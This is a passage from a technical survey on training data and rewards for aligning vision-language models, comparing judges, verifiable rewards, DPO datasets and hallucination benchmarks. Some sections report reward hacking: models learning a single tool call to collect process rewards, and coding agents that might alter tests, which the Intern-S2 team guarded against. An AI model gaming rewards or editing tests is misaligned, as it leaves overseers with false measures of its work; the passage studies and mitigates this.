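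Part of the difference comes from the measurement. The test uses the same kind of scoring program that supplied the computed reward, so a model can gain by learning what these programs reward. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the advantage also appears on new tasks, and each task has its own scoring program. The programs also agreed with individual human preferences slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-5.5, the best judge. People's agreement with each other limits this rate to 77%.

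How the model explores also matters, because even a reliable reward is of little use if all the rollouts look alike. A second run with the computed reward, labeled RLVR-SDE after an older method of adding randomness to the videos, reached only 0.504.

Judges overrated some wrong answers and underrated some correct ones. In one puzzle about mixing colors, three judges gave a ball of the wrong color at least 0.80, while the program gave it 0.40. In another, a correct pattern got 0.94 from the program and between 0.24 and 0.80 from the judges. Judges were also inconsistent. When Xu and colleagues reran the training judge on the same videos, the score changed in 74.5% of cases, even with the judge's randomness set to zero.

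Even small inconsistencies in a judge's scores matter when rewards are relative. If eight rollouts are equally wrong, a program gives them the same score and the model learns nothing from them. If a judge gives them slightly different scores, the resulting advantages are only noise, and methods that divide by the group's standard deviation make them larger.

The result applies most directly to tasks that have an exact solution and require the judge to detect fine visual details. Judging a VLM's text answers against a reference answer is much easier, so the gap could be smaller there.

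### Correct answers for the wrong reasons

A check on the final answer also rewards lucky guesses. If the model guesses at random on a question with four options, two of eight rollouts will be correct on average, and each of those gets an advantage of +0.86. Training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess, including false statements about the picture.

Difficulty filters do not remove multiple-choice questions that the model can only guess at. Twenty-four random guesses among four options have about a 99.9% chance of including both correct and wrong answers, so a question the model cannot solve appears suitably difficult. Asking for a number or a word instead of a letter makes lucky guesses much rarer.

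Checking the reasoning is harder than checking the answer. StepFun says that its verifier penalizes correct answers that rest on flawed or unsupported reasoning, but StepFun does not measure how well this works. GPT-OSS-120B can catch an algebra error or a contradiction, but it cannot tell whether "the chart shows 40 in March" is true because it cannot see the image. Before reinforcement learning began, the Qwen team filtered its reasoning training data to remove solutions with clear signs of guessing.

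Models can also game rewards for the process. The Qwen3-VL team trained models to examine images with tools, using one reward for the final answer and another for the reasoning and the use of tool results. In early experiments, models learned to make a single tool call, however many the task required, because that was enough to earn both rewards. The team added a third reward that compares the number of calls with a target that another model estimates. This discourages the shortcut, but a model could still reach the target by making unnecessary calls.

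*Intern-S2-Preview* describes a more limited correction for long tasks with tools. Normally, every step in a successful attempt gets the same positive advantage. The correction can reduce, remove or reverse that advantage for a step with a definite fault, such as a malformed or repeated tool call. If the attempt's advantage is +0.7 and a faulty step has a weight of −1, the tokens in that step get −0.7 and the other steps keep +0.7. This works for faults that a program can detect, but not for a misreading of the image that happens to lead to the correct answer.

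Models can also cheat by finding the answer instead of working it out. The Intern-S2-Preview team drew on public collections totaling about 215,000 coding and terminal tasks, where the reward depends on tests run on the finished work. To prevent cheating, the team hid the tests and reference solutions, removed the code's version history and restored any test files the model might have changed.

### Questions that do not need the image

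Comparing a model's answer with a stored one shows whether it is correct, but not whether the model used the image. If a geometry problem states every length in the text, a model can receive the full reward without using the diagram. Training on many such problems improves the model's mathematics but may make it rely even more on the text.

When preparing mathematics problems to teach reasoning before reinforcement learning, the Qwen team discarded every image problem that a text-only model, Qwen3-30B, solved without the image. This tests whether a problem needs its image more directly than StepFun's filter, in which a model assesses the image's relevance. But the result depends on the text model's ability, and a stronger model might solve more of the remaining problems. A lucky guess can also remove a useful question. Discarding a problem only after the text model solves it in several attempts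 would reduce this error.

A developer can also run the trained model without images. When Xu and colleagues did this with their puzzles, the score of one trained model that alternates between producing text and images fell from 0.638 to 0.064. Lee and colleagues saw a much smaller drop on MMMU-Pro. A program that creates puzzles can put all the necessary details in the picture, which is hard to guarantee for questions collected from exams.

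### Qualities that an answer key does not cover

Known answers are usually short, so checking against them reveals little about long responses. For example, before its preference training, VisionPsy-Nano had improved by 7.4 points on the 17 tests. But on 395 prompts that called for long answers, the share of responses stuck in endless repetition had risen from 1.0% to 4.3%. Most of the tests could not detect this because their answers end after a few words.

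Hashmi and colleagues corrected the problem with preference pairs. They sampled several responses to the same prompt and image, used simple rules to find repeated phrases and lines, and paired a response that ended normally with one that did not. After preference training, the number of responses that got stuck fell from 17 to 1 out of 395, while the average over the 17 tests stayed at 62.3. The method sorts responses as MMPR does, but uses a rule about repetition instead of a known answer.

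The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* notes that repetition, mixed languages and formatting errors occur too rarely for general reinforcement learning to correct them efficiently. The team therefore collected prompts known to cause these faults and penalized faulty responses to them.

Correct responses can also differ in length. Intern-S2-Preview's training gives shorter correct responses a larger share of the credit, but only on questions where enough rollouts succeed. Wrong responses receive no extra penalty for length, so the model can still explore on hard problems. In a comparison on a 35-billion-parameter version, this made responses much shorter while keeping rewards similar.

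Some faults in open-ended answers can be tested with questions whose answers can be checked. The Qwen team found that instruction tuning had left its models with strong but wrong expectations, and added tasks designed to trigger them, such as reading unusual clock times and counting objects that appear in unexpected numbers. If a picture showed a dog with five legs, a model would get no reward for answering "four". But the check covers only the question asked, so a model that answers "five" may still mention four legs when it describes the whole picture. Checking such descriptions requires object labels, a reward model or a person.

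## Choosing a data source for a given budget and goal

Published gains can't be used to rank sources of alignment data, because studies usually change the base model, the number of examples, the training loss and the source all at once. Zhang and colleagues, who developed an uncertainty-aware variant of DPO, list results for several methods applied to LLaVA-1.5-7B. The share of AMBER responses containing a hallucination is 34.3% for POVID with 17,000 examples, 24.5% for mDPO with 10,000 and 16.2% for RLAIF-V with 16,000. But mDPO also changed the loss, and RLAIF-V collected new answers in each of four rounds.

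Their own experiments separate the loss from the data. Before training, the hallucination rate was 34.7%.

| Loss | RLHF-V data (5,700 pairs) | RLAIF-V data (16,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 22.9% | 13.4% |
| Uncertainty-aware DPO | 17.4% | 12.5% |

With plain DPO, switching to the RLAIF-V dataset lowered the rate by 9.5 points. The new loss lowered it by 5.5 points on the smaller dataset and by only 0.9 on RLAIF-V. RLAIF-V is nearly three times as large, so part of its advantage may come from quantity.

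Training settings matter too. V-DPO's developers report that their method, another loss meant to improve on plain DPO, reached 27.3% on the same RLHF-V data, which is worse than the result Zhang and colleagues got with plain DPO.

### Equal amounts of data on one model

In 2024, Amirloo and colleagues removed most of these differences by training LLaVA-1.6-7B with DPO on 5,000 random examples from each of three datasets: RLHF-V (human corrections), VLFeedback (GPT-4V's ratings of answers from 12 models) and POVID (good answers paired with corrupted copies). They also trained on all of VLFeedback.

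| Training data | POPE | MMHalBench-Vision | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 | 68.13 |
| RLHF-V, 5,000 | 84.39 | 3.35 | 72.09 | 39.72 | 64.68 |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 43.21 | 68.03 |
| POVID, 5,000 | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 43.39 | 71.80 |
| VLFeedback, all 80,000 | 81.84 | 2.99 | 90.55 | 43.85 | 66.67 |

No dataset was best on every measure. RLHF-V gave the best score on MMHalBench-Vision, the hallucination test whose judge sees the image, but it cut the LLaVA-Bench score by almost nine points. Object recall also fell, so the model probably made fewer mistakes partly by saying less. POVID improved yes/no answers and completeness the most.

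The last row shows how much dataset size can distort a comparison. Training on all of VLFeedback raised the LLaVA-Bench score above that of the untrained 34B model from the same family (88.35). With only 5,000 examples, most of that advantage disappeared, and the POPE score no longer fell.

Small differences in the table mean little. Adding RLHF-V's remaining 700 or so examples lowered the MM-Vet score from 39.72 to 37.16, and the untrained model's LLaVA-Bench score is 80.85 in most of the paper's tables but 78.96 in one. The score reported for each method is also the best from several learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths. VLFeedback's gain of 2.25 points with 5,000 examples could therefore be noise, though RLHF-V's loss on LLaVA-Bench is too large to dismiss that way.

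### Which part of a preference pair matters

Amirloo and colleagues then changed one part of the data at a time. They started from the VLFeedback pairs whose rejected answers contain errors that GPT-4 inserted, and every version had 5,000 examples.

| Questions | Chosen answers | POPE | MMHalBench-Vision | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From nine datasets | From 12 models | 85.59 | 3.33 | 86.65 | 37.98 |
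| From LLaVA's instruction data | From 12 models | 87.63 | 2.96 | 86.55 | 41.47 |
| From LLaVA's instruction data | GPT-4V only | 86.78 | 3.02 | 86.77 | 40.14 |
| From LLaVA's instruction data | LLaVA-1.5-7B only | 87.52 | 3.01 | 88.64 | 42.16 |

The LLaVA questions worked about as well overall as the more varied set, even though the model had already been trained on them during instruction tuning. The varied questions helped on MMHalBench-Vision, while the LLaVA questions did better on POPE and MM-Vet. A team with a small budget can therefore reuse its instruction data before collecting new questions.

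The last two rows suggest that selecting answers is a better first use of the budget than paying a strong model to write them. Answers from the weaker LLaVA-1.5-7B did as well as GPT-4V's, but only after they were selected using GPT-4V's ratings.

The quality of the inserted errors also mattered. In side experiments, using a weaker language model to write the errors made the trained model worse, as did marking the rejected answers with obvious tags. An error that a reader can spot without the picture does little to train the model to use the picture.

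### Fixed pairs against fresh answers

The datasets above supply offline pairs, which exist before training starts. For online DPO, LLaVA-1.6-7B instead wrote new answers as it trained, and the larger LLaVA-1.6-34B decided which was better. Mixed DPO chose at random between a dataset pair and a fresh one, with equal probability. These runs used the full datasets:

| Questions and method | POPE | MMHalBench-Vision | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
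|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID, offline | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.63 | 40.60 |
| POVID, online | 86.49 | 2.94 | 82.61 | 43.26 |
| POVID, mixed | 88.03 | 3.10 | 82.75 | 42.80 |
| RLHF-V, offline | 83.86 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 37.16 |
| RLHF-V, online | 85.40 | 3.27 | 79.66 | 41.01 |
| RLHF-V, mixed | 85.57 | 3.16 | 78.46 | 41.10 |

On POVID, mixing offline and online pairs kept the offline pairs' advantage on POPE and the online pairs' advantage on LLaVA-Bench. On RLHF-V, online training alone was about as good as mixing.

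Online training with RLHF-V's images and questions, but none of its human corrections, scored as well on MMHalBench-Vision as training with the corrections. It also avoided most of the drop in LLaVA-Bench scores that the corrections caused. For this model, a free judge was at least as useful as the human corrections, probably because the corrections were made to other models' answers.

However, the judge has to be good. After the 7B model was trained on its own judgments of its answers to POVID's questions, it scored 2.72 on MMHalBench-Vision, no better than before, and its MM-Vet score fell to 40.73.

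The training loss also affects how much a dataset appears to harm a model. With IPO and SLiC, two alternatives to DPO, models trained on the full POVID data scored 82.34 and 81.99 on LLaVA-Bench, compared with 78.63 for DPO. POVID's apparent harm to conversation therefore comes partly from how DPO uses the preference pairs.

### How later comparisons change the picture

Xing and colleagues compared their method, Re-Align, with several cheaper ones on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the differences were mostly small:

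| Method | POPE, adversarial | HallusionBench | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.10 | 46.32 | 31.6 | 64.1 | 50.03 |
| POVID | 85.06 | 46.68 | 31.8 | 67.3 | 49.80 |
| CSR | 85.00 | 46.94 | 31.6 | 68.3 | 47.02 |
| SIMA | 85.03 | 45.27 | 32.0 | 66.9 | 50.04 |
| Re-Align | 85.16 | 47.62 | 32.1 | 67.7 | 50.06 |

The highest and lowest MM-Vet scores differ by the equivalent of about one answer. Every method raised the LLaVA-Bench score by three or four points, so that test does little to show which source is best. STIC, tested on LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, changed most scores by less than a point but lowered VizWiz from 59.85 to 54.21. None of these tests measures invented objects in free descriptions, where POVID, CSR and SIMA had reported their clearest gains.

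Human comparisons show no clear advantage at equal dataset size either. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) used plain DPO to train LLaVA-1.5-7B separately on 10,000 examples from VLFeedback and on the 10,000 human comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF. The AMBER hallucination rate fell from 36.4% to 34.5% with VLFeedback and to 33.7% with the human data. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 54.7% to 49.0% with VLFeedback but rose to 58.3% with the human data. VLFeedback's answers come from stronger and more varied models, so this comparison does not isolate the value of human judgment.

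#### Easy and hard pairs

Qiu and colleagues are mainly concerned that DPO learns too much from pairs that are easy to tell apart. They worked with BPO, a set of 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers come from weakened images or inserted errors. The released BPO model, trained with plain DPO from LLaVA-1.5-7B, improved on LLaVA-Bench (63.8 to 70.5) but dropped sharply on GQA (62.0 to 45.3) and the multiple-choice test SEED-Bench (66.1 to 57.8).

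DA-DPO estimates how easy each pair is from two gaps between the chosen and rejected answers: the gap in CLIP similarity to the image, and the gap in log-probability under an existing VLM. It converts each gap to a value between 0 and 1, takes a weighted average $g$ and adjusts the loss:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big((1+g)\,\beta\,[\rho(x,y_w) - \rho(x,y_l)]\big)\right]$$

The easiest pairs thus get almost twice the usual $\beta$. As with MM-RLHF's weighting, this gives them more influence early in training and less later, once the log-ratios differ by about 4.4 (with $\beta$ at 0.2). Qiu and colleagues want clear pairs to count for less, whereas MM-RLHF's weighting is meant to make them count for more.

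This change recovered most of the loss, with scores of 59.8 on GQA and 64.8 on SEED-Bench, and raised LLaVA-Bench to 75.4. The plain DPO model came from another team, so its training settings may explain part of the gap. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qiu and colleagues do not attribute the plain DPO model to another team. The 13B model's SEED-Bench score fell from 67.5 to 53.5 with plain DPO and to 61.4 with DA-DPO.

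They also split BPO into quarters by difficulty and trained on each separately. When they measured difficulty with CLIP, 41.3% of Object HalBench descriptions contained an invented object after training on the hardest quarter, compared with 52.7% for the easiest. When they measured it with the VLM, the second-hardest quarter did best, at 42.3%, with no steady trend across quarters. The hardest quarter includes pairs whose labels are wrong, so a developer should not keep only the hardest examples.

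Deleting easy pairs did not work as well as reweighting. Removing the easiest quarter improved the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 43.3% to 38.3%, but the SEED-Bench score fell further, from 57.7 to 51.1.

#### Different labels for the same answers

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the preference label. They drew two answers at random for each VLFeedback question and used five methods to decide which was better, keeping the rest of the training the same.

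One method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a model's internal vectors as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features respond only to image tokens, some only to text tokens, and some, the shared features, to both. An answer's score is the fraction of its active shared features that the image also activates. If an answer about a beach activates shared features for sand, women and a volleyball net, and the image activates only the first two, the score is 2/3. The method needs no judge, but it requires access to the model's internals and a separate autoencoder for each model.

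The AMBER hallucination rates were:

| Labels | LLaVA-1.5-7B, off-policy | LLaVA-1.5-7B, on-policy | InternVL3-8B, off-policy | InternVL3-8B, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.6% | 35.6% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Judge model | 32.7% | 28.7% | 63.2% | 60.6% |
| CLIP similarity | 30.4% | not tested | 63.3% | not tested |
| CLIP and VLM likelihood | 31.9% | not tested | 61.5% | not tested |
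| Ordinary autoencoder | 39.5% | not tested | 59.1% | not tested |
| New autoencoder | 17.2% | 23.8% | 57.4% | 45.4% |

The off-policy judge labels are GPT-4V's ratings from VLFeedback. Training on them made InternVL3-8B worse on all seven hallucination measures. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, free CLIP labels did slightly better than GPT-4V's ratings.

The 17.2% figure deserves less weight because the new autoencoder preferred the shorter answer in 76% of the off-policy pairs, and the trained model's AMBER coverage fell from 51.8% to 48.0%. When both answers came from the model being trained (on-policy), their lengths were much closer, and coverage was slightly higher than with the judge's labels. The on-policy columns are therefore better evidence. They show the new labels beating the judge's by 4.9 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 15.2 points on InternVL3-8B.

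Liang and colleagues also compared models on images where both mentioned the same real objects, and the advantage remained. They did not train a model on pairs that simply favor the shorter answer, which would have shown how much length alone contributes.

The study gives a reason to distrust judge labels, even from newer models. When the researchers added cautious phrases and filler to 96 MMHal-Bench answers without changing the claims, Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the edited answers higher, by an average of 0.17 to 0.20 points out of 6. After DPO on GPT-4V's labels, LLaVA-1.5-7B used 2.3 times as many cautious phrases. A developer can check for this bias before training by counting such phrases in the chosen and rejected answers.

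### Do gains on LLaVA-1.5 carry over?

Much of the evidence about data sources comes from LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023 with obvious faults to correct. Results on newer models are mixed:

| Study | Model and training | AMBER hallucination rate | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DPO | 21.1% to 20.5% | Coverage, 54.6% to 54.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DPO on RLHF-V | 44.4% to 22.6% | Yes/no accuracy, 90.0% to 86.2% |
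| Qiu and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, DPO on BPO | 70.4% to 59.0% | Coverage, 74.8% to 66.5%; LLaVA-Bench, 80.0 to 72.9 |
| Liang and colleagues | InternVL3-8B, on-policy DPO with autoencoder labels | 62.4% to 45.4% | Coverage, 71.2% to 71.1% |

In the two Qwen results, Zou and colleagues found almost no effect from DPO, while Zhang and colleagues saw the rate fall by half. The smaller Qwen model started with more errors. Zhang and colleagues also report a learning rate 20 times that of Zou and colleagues, so the model Zhang and colleagues trained may simply have changed more. It also became more cautious, and its MMHal-Bench score fell slightly, from 2.62 to 2.53.

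Zou and colleagues report a larger DPO gain on LLaVA-1.5 (from 40.4% to 34.5%) than on Qwen, but this comparison is not reliable evidence that the benefit shrinks on better models. Three of their four AMBER figures for the LLaVA-1.5 run match those that Qiu and colleagues give for DPO on VLFeedback, a different training set, so the figures may come from earlier work.

Preference data that helps one model can hurt another, and BPO's data is the clearest example. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's LLaVA-Bench score but lowered that of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, whose own answers were already better. DA-DPO recovered little of this loss, reaching 73.7. Results on MM-Vet are similar. POVID reports that every preference dataset it tested improved LLaVA-1.5, but in Apple's tests none of the three datasets raised LLaVA-1.6-7B above its starting score.

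Hallucination can still fall on newer models, but a gain in helpfulness on LLaVA-1.5 doesn't reliably predict a similar gain on them. The best result without a loss of coverage used the model's own answers. All the newer models tested have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so these results don't show what would help the strongest systems of late 2026.

### The sources side by side

The entries below describe tendencies. A careful filter or a different loss can change them.

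| Source | Data needed | Outside help | Main cost | Tends to improve | Tends to regress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Images | Teacher model | Teacher calls and filtering | Tasks missing from existing data | Caution about details the student cannot see |
| Damaged images | Images and questions, sometimes reference answers | None, or a small text model | A few GPU-hours | Completeness, conversation | Short-answer tests |
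| Inserted errors | Good existing answers | Strong language model | One call per answer | Yes/no accuracy, completeness | Expert knowledge |
| Corrections | The model's own answers | People, or a strong VLM | Slow work on each answer | Faithfulness | Conversation, completeness |
| Human comparisons | Several answers per question | Annotators | About 30 cents for a simple choice in 2023, several minutes for a long ranking | Conversation, safety | Harmless requests, if the data reward refusal |
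| External scorer | Several answers per question | Judge or reward model | Under a cent per question, or GPU time | Conversation; faithfulness if it checks each claim | Plain style, yes/no accuracy |
| Self-judgment | Images, often with questions | None, or CLIP | Repeated sampling | Tasks the model usually gets right | Tasks where it repeats one mistake |
| Checkable answers | Questions with known answers | A program or matching model | Many rollouts | Charts, mathematics, locating objects | Long open-ended answers |

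### Fewer hallucinations with no labeling budget

Suppose a team has an open 7B model, 5,000 photographs with questions and eight GPUs, but cannot pay annotators or a commercial judge.

The cheapest first step is to use a public dataset. Plain DPO on RLAIF-V's pairs cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER from 34.7% to 13.4%. A public dataset is most likely to work if the team's model resembles the models that wrote the dataset's answers. For a newer model, the InternVL3 results suggest that newly generated answers work better.

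The team could then sample four answers to each question and have a larger open VLM check them claim by claim, as RLAIF-V does. At six claims per answer, the larger model would answer 120,000 yes/no questions, which takes computing time but incurs no fees. The team should pair answers of similar length. If all four answers to a question share a mistake, the team can take the chosen answer from its instruction data.

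A second run on the same pairs with random labels shows whether the checking was worthwhile. If random labels do nearly as well, the team can skip the 120,000 questions next time.

The test set should be large enough to detect the expected gain. With 300 descriptions and a hallucination rate near 40%, two models need to differ by about 8 points for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000, about 4 points is enough. The team should reject the new model if its coverage drops noticeably, even if its hallucination rate looks very low.

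### Safer answers with a small human budget

Suppose the team has $3,000 for human judgments. At 30 cents each, that buys 10,000 judgments. Judging harmful material takes more care, so the team would actually get fewer.

Spending the whole budget on new training pairs would be a mistake, because public data such as VLGuard, mixed with ordinary examples like those in the model's own instruction data, already provide much of the benefit.

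People are more useful for testing and for borderline cases. The team could write 250 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that look sensitive, such as questions about a medical photograph or a kitchen knife. If two people judged the answers to all 500 before and after training, the 2,000 judgments would cost $600.

Another $1,200 would cover 1,000 difficult pairs, with two people rating each pair once for safety and once for helpfulness. Good candidates are pairs for which a judge model picks a different answer when the order of the answers is reversed. The remaining $1,200 can pay for third opinions and a second round of testing.

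A thousand pairs are too few to train a separate model of harm, since the cost model in Safe RLHF-V was barely better than chance with 5,000 pairs. The team can instead add them to a public preference set and use DPO. It should judge the result on both the harmful and the harmless requests in the test. If the model refuses 240 of the 250 harmful requests but also 60 of the harmless ones, the team should add more ordinary examples before adding more safety data.

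### Better chart reasoning with known answers

In the last case, the team has 5,000 charts drawn from tables, each with a question and a correct answer. The team needs no preference labels, because a program can check the model's answers. The program should require an exact match for names and allow a small margin for values read off an axis.

The team samples 16 answers to each question, or 80,000 in total. Suppose the model always succeeds on 1,900 questions, always fails on 900 and gets mixed results on 2,200. The mixed group is the one to train on. If a text-only model can solve 200 of those questions without the chart, removing them leaves 2,000.

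Before discarding the 900 failures, the team should check 50 by hand to see whether the stored answers are wrong, the labels are too small to read, or the model lacks a skill. If the model lacks a skill, a teacher model can write explanations, and the team can fine-tune on those that reach the stored answer.

Reinforcement learning would need 48,000 more answers, with 8 rollouts per question and three passes over the 2,000 questions. A team without the equipment for that can pair correct and incorrect answers from the 80,000 it already has and train on the pairs with DPO.

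The test should include charts made with other plotting programs and, as in HallusionBench, some charts redrawn with different values. The team should also repeat the test after any later training against hallucination. Such training made Zou and colleagues' model much worse at reading the documents in KIE-HVQA, and chart questions also require reading small text.
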